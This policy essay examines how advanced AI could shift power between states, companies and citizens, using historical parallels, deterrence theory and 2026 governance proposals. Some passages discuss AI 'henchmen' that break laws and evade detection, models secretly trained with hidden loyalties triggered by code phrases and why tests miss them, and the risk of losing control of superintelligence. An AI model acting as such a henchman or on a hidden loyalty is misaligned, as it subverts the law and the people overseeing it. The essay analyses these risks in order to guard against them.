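Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier examine both dangers in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They start from Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor, in which the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other, and argue that AGI could push a free country out of the corridor on either side. A state that used AGI for surveillance and enforcement could become too strong for its citizens to resist. If companies and private groups gained AGI while public agencies lagged behind, the state could lose its authority and become too weak to govern them.

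They trace these effects through three parts of government. AI could take over decisions that officials now make with their own judgement, agencies could reorganise around AI systems instead of staff, and the ways citizens make their wishes known could change. Tax collection is an example of how the first change could either strengthen or weaken the state. AI inspectors could examine every return, with no official able to show leniency. If taxpayers had good AI and the tax office did not, they could file more appeals than it had time to read.

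In the 2026 dispute, each side accused the other of pushing the country towards one of these edges. Anthropic feared a government that could watch everyone, while Hegseth feared a company with a veto over the armed forces. Bullock and his co-authors present a theory and do not measure how likely either outcome is. A country could also suffer both at once if its government dominated its citizens with AI it could no longer control.

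### The East India Company

Britain once had to rein in a company that was itself a military power. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. After its army defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, it turned from a trader into a government, and in 1765 it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Its officials made fortunes, and it kept collecting taxes during the Bengal famine of 1770, which killed millions. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

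When the East India Company ran out of money in 1772, Parliament had a chance to take more control of it. In return for a loan of £1.4 million, the Regulating Act of 1773 made the directors show ministers their correspondence about government and war, and put a governor-general and council in charge of Bengal. In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed to transfer the company's powers to commissioners named by Parliament. Opponents objected that his party would gain a vast number of jobs to give to its friends, and George III had the bill defeated in the House of Lords. Like today's critics of nationalisation, Fox's opponents worried more about strengthening the government than about leaving the company badly run.

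William Pitt's India Act of 1784 divided the power instead. A board of ministers could overrule the directors on government, war and revenue, while the company kept its trade and most of its appointments. Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. In 1853 it replaced the company's control of civil service appointments with competitive examinations. Much of the company's army in Bengal rebelled in 1857. In 1858, 85 years after the first act, the Crown took over the company's territories and soldiers.

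Parliament could take so long to bring the East India Company under control because the company never threatened London. Its soldiers were months away by sea, its directors lived within reach of English courts, and it relied on the Royal Navy. It also had to ask Parliament to renew its charter, usually every twenty years, which gave ministers a chance to set new terms. An AI company has no charter that expires, and the ministries that are supposed to supervise it may already be using its systems.

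## Rival states, nuclear weapons and AI

No court or legislature has authority over the United States and China as Parliament had over the East India Company, so the commitment problem applies to them directly. A state that expects to fall far behind may attack while it still has a good chance of winning, which political scientists call preventive war.

The idea is much older than Powell's model. Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. As Chadefaux (2011) notes in *Bargaining over power*, the historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But a list of wars leaves out the shifts that ended peacefully. The years from 1945 to 1949 are a better test, because officials in Washington knew a very large shift was coming and did not go to war to stop it.

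### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. In the four years between, only the United States could destroy a city with a single bomb.

Several prominent people wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if any country that was not a firm American ally began making atomic weapons, the United States should destroy its ability to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had been jailed for his writing against the First World War, wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. Winston Churchill, then in opposition, argued in October 1948 that the West should force a settlement before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

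Some of the loudest calls for preventive war came after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. A few days later General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if he got the order. The Air Force suspended Anderson, and Truman later sent Matthews to Ireland as ambassador. On 1 September Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

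The military case was also weak. The United States had only 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

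American officials also thought they had more time. Groves had guessed that the Soviet Union might need 20 years. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

This history is consistent with Powell's theory, which predicts war only if the coming loss is large compared with the cost of fighting. The cost would have been enormous, and the loss was smaller than it looked, because the United States had about 300 bombs in 1950 and the Soviet Union had perhaps five. But the theory is easy to fit to the facts afterwards, and it would also have explained an attack by Truman in 1948. It also leaves out Truman's moral objection, whose weight is hard to judge because the practical arguments were also against attacking. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites, but the president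 again let the rival test its bomb.

### Iraq and the problem of hidden weapons

Groves's and the CIA's mistakes fit the argument in Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) that the dangerous build-ups are the ones a rival has to guess at. Suppose a war would do a state 10 units of harm, and facing an enemy with a new weapon would do it 40. The state does better to attack whenever it thinks the chance that its enemy is arming is above one in four. If that chance is really 30 percent, seven out of ten such attacks will hit a country that was not arming.

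Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The US government said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors, who had left in 1998 and returned in late 2002, found no such weapons. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles and abandoned its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein left some doubt about his weapons, partly to deter Iran. Historians still dispute how much other motives mattered, but the US government justified the war by citing a shift in power that was not happening.

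### A lead that might never close

Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, it and the United States could deter each other. Some people expect advanced AI to have the opposite effect. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this view the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. On this view, AI first takes over AI research, so even a small lead starts to widen by itself. The leader then uses its systems to develop new weapons, such as cyberattacks that stop a rival from launching its missiles and defences that shoot down any it does launch, so the rival's nuclear weapons no longer protect it.

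A government that believed this would have a stronger reason to attack early than Truman had, since it could not expect to catch up later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted a government AGI project, acknowledges the danger of last-ditch sabotage. He proposes offering China a deal once America is clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the benefits of AI if China agreed not to build its own. But by then China would have no way to punish the United States for breaking the deal. The offer would be easier to believe while China could still do serious damage.

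### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using that capacity for damage to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

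The argument is that every state has reason to stop any rival project that gets close to superintelligence. A country that had superintelligence to itself might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs", and a country that rushed to build it might lose control of it. Both outcomes threaten every other state.

A state could spy on a rival's AI laboratory, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling of the rival's data centres and, as a last resort, fire missiles at them. Large data centres are hard to hide and harder to protect, so the threat is believable. A government that expects rivals to stop its project this way has little reason to start a race for dominance.

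Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already roughly describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they want governments to build data centres far from cities, allow some inspection and state in advance how they would escalate. MAIM would thus rely on Debs and Monteiro's point that states do not start a build-up that others can see and will stop.

However, AI research is much harder to observe than a missile silo. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show what it is computing, and a better training method may not need a new building. Spies could help, but a government that relied on them alone would be guessing about its rival's AI research, as the United States guessed about Iraq's weapons programmes.

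It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss, while under MAIM it must decide to strike before any harm has happened. AI already writes most of the code at some companies, and there is no obvious event between that and AI doing the research by itself. A government could advance in small steps, none of them serious enough to justify a war. A rival that chose an early trigger to be safe would have to attack ordinary commercial research.

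Sabotage could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. A country whose power grid is hit by a cyberattack may not know whether missiles will follow. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 without causing a war. But Iran was far weaker than its attackers, and it soon replaced the machines. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq continued its nuclear work in secret and spent far more on it. If sabotaged AI projects also became secret, governments would know even less about one another, which would make a mistaken attack more likely.

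The best defence of MAIM is that frightened governments would try sabotage anyway, so it is better to agree on the steps beforehand. That is a reasonable argument for hotlines and for keeping data centres away from cities, but a weaker one for relying on the threat of sabotage.

### Racing or holding back

Racing for dominance makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds and keep its lead. Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with an extinction doctrine, whose supporters agree that superintelligence could come soon but think nobody is on course to control it. Andrea Miotti, a co-author, runs a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, but the paper is right that much of the disagreement is about control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that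 it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than people.

Governments are more likely to keep an agreement to develop AI slowly if they believe the technology is dangerous. Suppose that two states each value winning the race at 100, developing AI slowly together at 50, and losing control of it at −100. If one keeps the agreement, the other can cheat and race alone. With a 20 percent chance of losing control, cheating is worth 80 − 20 = 60, which is more than the 50 from cooperating. With a 30 percent chance, it is worth only 70 − 30 = 40, and the agreement would hold even without inspectors. If the two governments disagree about the danger, the less worried one will be more tempted to cheat.

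Inspections would help in the first case, and so would limits on what each side owns. In Powell's model, states bargain only over how to share benefits. Chadefaux lets them also bargain over weapons, so a rising state can give up some of its future strength. In his model, war then never occurs, however large or fast the shift would have been. He cites the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles.

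He also explains why such deals fail in practice. Other countries may take advantage of them, politicians at home may block them, or the asset they cover may bring wealth as well as military strength. AI chips have all three problems, and the last is the most serious, because a data centre that could design weapons also serves banks and hospitals. One side's restraint may not be enough either. Chadefaux gives the example of France, which pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914. Germany declared war on it four days later.

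The first attempt to share control of the atomic bomb failed over who should go first. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority was inspecting and controlling atomic energy everywhere, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each feared that the other would stop cooperating after getting what it wanted.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

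American and Chinese policy now combines competition with some limited joint restraint. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held an AI dialogue in September while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced that the talks would continue. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the word "artificial".

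On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials from the two militaries had met in Washington the week before to discuss communication in a crisis. These channels can close when they matter most, as when Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan (UA.News, *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*).

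Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in an interview the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes and to let no major operation begin without a human decision (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no limits on weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, in Czech). Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

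Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, without details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how the other could check compliance. Such commitments still have some value, since the players in Abbink and colleagues' experiment fought less when they could talk, even though nothing they said was binding. But they would not reassure a government that expected its rival to pull permanently ahead.

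On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

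Chips are awkward to trade because they strengthen the buyer in the next negotiation. Powell describes the same problem with territory, such as the Golan Heights. Washington therefore licenses nothing better than Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, and Trump has suggested selling the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the best. Export controls slow the growth of China's power, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to fear falling behind.

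### How far behind is China?

Bessent says that China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind". He was defending the export controls at the time, but other evidence shows a large gap in computing power. In a dataset of AI supercomputers that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power and China about 15 percent. The dataset covers only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, and Chinese companies also rent computers abroad, which the November rule is meant to stop.

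The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. Epoch AI estimated that from 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, four months after OpenAI previewed its first such model. Companies can learn from published research and from rivals' products, which has so far made a lead in models easier to close than a lead in chips.

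A seven-month lead is too short for either side to count on a lasting military advantage, and China has a good chance of overtaking. Automated research could change that by turning a lead of months into one of years, as Cotra argues it could among companies. Nobody has observed a speed-up on that scale, and a rival that copied the methods could speed up too. But a government that expected such a speed-up would have to decide how to respond while the gap was still only months.

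## Measures to protect institutions

Most safeguards against a sudden shift in power caused by AI are still proposals. Their supporters want to keep armed force and income spread among many people, let outsiders see what AI companies and governments are doing, and slow AI development enough for institutions to adjust. A government that fears falling behind a rival has little patience for such safeguards at home.

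### Force

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including their owner, much as soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly criminal orders. The law would impose duties on the agents themselves without giving them rights. The paper warns of "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for whoever they serve and try to avoid getting caught. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry most about agents that work for the state.

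Anthropic already does something like this in training. Under the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company says it also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it. A government could also ask another supplier for a model without this restriction.

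A law-following machine needs a clear law and time to apply it. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule against Yoon's declaration of martial law, while machines outside the Assembly would have had minutes. But an order to drag out legislators is easier to judge than the declaration itself, and refusing that order would have been enough to protect the Assembly's vote. Law-following machines give no protection against a leader who changes the law first. The German police had a signed emergency decree for many of their arrests in early 1933, and law-following machines would have made those arrests too.

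The duty to refuse is also useless if someone has secretly trained the model to make an exception for him. Davidson and colleagues want outside experts to test for such hidden loyalties. If a model acts on a hidden loyalty in one situation out of 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 random situations has about a 10 percent chance of finding it, and one who tries 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance. Neither is likely to find a loyalty triggered by a long code phrase, so outsiders probably learn more by inspecting the training data and who had access to it than by testing only the finished model.

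Davidson and colleagues also want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of being disloyal. If one company equips the whole army, there is a 5 percent chance of losing control of all of it. If three companies each equip a third, the chance that two or more are disloyal is 0.7 percent, but the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 14 percent. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal forces can stop the disloyal ones, and past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. The calculation also assumes that one company's disloyalty doesn't make the others' more likely, which would be wrong if one head of government had pressured all three.

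The Pentagon already has several AI suppliers, which made it easier to do without Anthropic. Having several suppliers protects a state from a disloyal company, but it also makes it harder for a company to restrain a lawless state. Limits written into law would not depend on any supplier. According to Saanya Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed limits on the domestic use of autonomous weapons and restrictions on data brokers in a June 2026 essay.

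### Income

If AI replaces taxpayers, governments could tax the AI. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. A 10 percent tax would add 10 cents to every dollar a customer spends on a model's output. Because an AI company could understate how many tokens its model had used, the cloud company that runs the model would count them. It would first try to estimate the number from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the model. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, which would help governments of countries without AI companies.

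Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, which keeps the tax from discouraging investment but misses much of the automation that would shrink the payroll. A firm that replaced its clerks with AI agents would pay nothing on the agents' tokens. Companies could also run freely available models on their own computers, where no cloud provider would count the tokens. The tax would also raise little at first. Even if it had covered every dollar Anthropic earned at its May 2026 rate, it would have raised less than $5 billion a year, about a thousandth of federal revenue.

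A public stake in AI companies would give citizens a share of the profits whether or not they still earned wages. Alaska's Permanent Fund has done something similar with oil money, paying residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, when the state was short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the payment. The state's supreme court upheld the veto because the constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2018 voters elected a governor who promised larger payments, but the legislature has mostly paid less than the old formula required.

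Another problem with a government stake is that it could make the government less dependent on taxpayers. In August 2025 the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. If it took similar stakes in the leading AI companies and their profits grew large enough, it would have an independent income, like the rulers of oil states. Shares in citizens' own names would avoid this, but people can sell them. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them for very little, while a few businessmen ended up with the most valuable companies.

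Irwin and colleagues argue that governments must pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their people. Early adoption would set up the administration and give millions of recipients a reason to defend the payments. But a later legislature could repeal the law once workers could no longer put pressure on it by threatening to strike, which is the commitment problem again. Recipients of an AI dividend would have only their votes to protect it, unlike the men paid from Augustus's military treasury, who had weapons.

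### Oversight

Citizens and legislators cannot bargain over what they do not know. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they could publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI promised to match it.

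The access has already given outsiders information they could not have gotten from finished products. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

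Amodei takes bank supervisors who work inside banks as his model. That precedent is encouraging, but it also shows the limits of supervision. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had seen many of its weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time. When it failed in March 2023, they had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the number at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

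On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an outside auditor, and to have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

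Under the accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". That test is sensible for hacking or biological weapons, which the text mentions, but it would not catch a chief executive who intended the model to serve him. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law.

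California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. They must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eleven minutes in May. Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic for writing one safety framework to satisfy the California law while keeping a separate policy. Illinois also has an audit law. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

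Courts and legislatures also need AI of their own, or they will depend on the executive to explain what its systems do. In September 2025 the House of Representatives announced an AI assistant for up to 6,000 of its staff, far fewer than the three million people with access to the Pentagon's chatbot. Congress has neglected its own expertise before. In 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science for two decades at a cost of about $20 million a year. Amodei's June essay, as Ojha summarises it, would also give citizens a right to use AI in their dealings with the state. Equal access offers less protection if every branch of government rents the same company's model, because a hidden loyalty in that model could affect them all.

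### Time

All these measures take years to set up. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. His September essay proposes slowing AI progress in three steps. Companies would first admit evaluators, then those in democracies would coordinate on standards and limits, and finally governments would seek an agreement with China. The second step may need exemptions from antitrust law, since rivals would be agreeing to hold back. Each company would be tempted to cheat, as English landowners were when the law forbade them to outbid one another for workers.

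Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turns this into principles for a law. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, but wants the industry to slow down enough to proceed safely. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a leading model, began using one internally or released one. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Outside evaluators would become compulsory. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) lists these principles and two others that deal directly with speed.

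One measure is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Suppose a company needs six months to develop its next model, and each model halves the time needed for the one after it. Without a wait, the first four models would take about 11 months and the next four about three weeks. If a waiting period meant that each model took at least 75 days, the first four would take 14 months and the next four another 10 months. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait. Amodei would exempt safety work and let a qualified agency lengthen the period.

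His other principle would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a limit on computing power. An agency such as CAISSI, the federal centre that tests AI models, would set the thresholds. The essay suggests no values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

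Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself, in steps that Amodei calls experiments. It postponed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is trying out a 14-day waiting period. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated how long each measure would delay advanced AI in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). His model suggests that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because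 the rest of the research would continue. These are middle values from very wide ranges, and they assume the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, waiting periods alone seem unlikely to give a legislature time to do much.

Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and try hard for a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to China. His plan fits the evidence that the gap between the two countries' models is small better than a purely American slowdown does, but it needs a treaty whose terms inspectors can check, and no such treaty exists.

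On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, because even a system that shared human values could become too clever for anyone to control. Companies would agree on thresholds and show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word, as a main yardstick. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

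OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The essay leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei's plan is stronger on enforcement because a law can impose penalties. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) notes, but Trump could still veto a bill.

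### A moat around the leaders

Some critics see these proposals as a way for the leading companies to protect their position. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to suit the company it is supposed to control. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's fears were sincere. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, whose reaction appears in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), argues that rules written for companies that can afford large legal teams let those companies shape the rules and shut others out. This argument does not depend on the companies' motives.

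The charge applies more to some of Amodei's principles than to others. Compulsory audits and testing cost roughly the same for a company with $1 billion in revenue as for one with $50 billion, so they favour the larger company. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but a newcomer would face the full requirements just as it became a serious competitor. A waiting period, by contrast, slows the leader and lets others catch up, because it applies to models that are much more capable than existing ones.

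Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes the voluntary steps instead, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and only Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to begin. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The writer accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus is legally dangerous. The complaint about verification is fair, and outside evaluators with real access could answer most of it.

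### Safety and spread power

A rule strong enough to stop a reckless AI company gives someone the power to stop companies, and that person may abuse it. Suppose each AI company has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe by accident. With ten companies, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 percent. If a government merged them into a single careful project, the accident risk would fall to 1 percent. But if whoever ran that project had an 8 percent chance a year of using it to seize power, the country would be hardly any safer. Nobody knows the real figures, which is one reason people who fear both dangers disagree about what to do. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), Altman named both losing control of the future to AI and the concentration of power in one person or company as dangers in September.

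Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who would have the power to shut it down. Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgement calls while the science of measuring risk is so poor, but he would still let the government block models because he trusts companies less. The June order against Anthropic's models shows how much officials can already do without a court. A statute could extend that power, but it could also limit it by requiring published reasons and a quick appeal.

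Amodei told CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and suggested joint oversight by several elected governments, which he expects to take years. The newsletter Obsolete replies that no public ever voted to build machines meant to replace its labour, and that a democratic process would begin with that question. Responding to a related charge, in an answer reproduced by Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that handing government to AI would be wrong even if AI governed better, for the same reason that autocracy is wrong. This is a good argument against rule by AI, but it doesn't answer the objection that a few companies decided for everyone to build these machines.

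One long-standing response to concentrated power is to divide it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth force in society, alongside the people, the state and business, and building checks among all four at several levels of government. The paper argues that AI's decisions now matter enough for constitutions to take account of it, but does not claim that AI is a person. Because companies train these systems, however, one meant to restrain business or the state may be no more independent than its maker.

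A more modest division would separate the power to find a danger from the power to act on it. Evaluators could publish their findings but could not order anyone to act on them. An agency could block a model for a limited time, and a court with its own technical staff could overturn the order. A president who wanted to misuse the system would need the cooperation of all three bodies. This arrangement would also be slower, which could matter if a model were spreading across the internet.

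### Sunset clauses and independent review

A sunset clause makes a power expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Under Amodei's plan, an agency could lengthen the waiting period at its own discretion. With a sunset clause, it would have to ask Congress to renew that power every few years and defend how it had used it, much as the East India Company had to ask Parliament for a new charter.

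Sunset clauses have a mixed record in the United States. In 2001 Congress gave the FBI wide powers to obtain business records, set them to expire in 2005, and then renewed them repeatedly. The National Security Agency secretly used these powers to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed this in 2013, and when the powers came up for renewal in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection. The clause did not stop the programme while it was secret, but it forced Congress to vote once the public knew. Sunset clauses also depend on a legislature that is able to refuse renewal. Hitler's Enabling Act was limited to four years, but by 1937 the Reichstag had no opposition members left, and it renewed the act.

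Independent reviewers can supply the information needed to make such a vote meaningful. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency, concluded in January 2014 that the phone programme had no adequate legal basis. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Reviewers of government AI would need protection from dismissal, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to give officials that protection.
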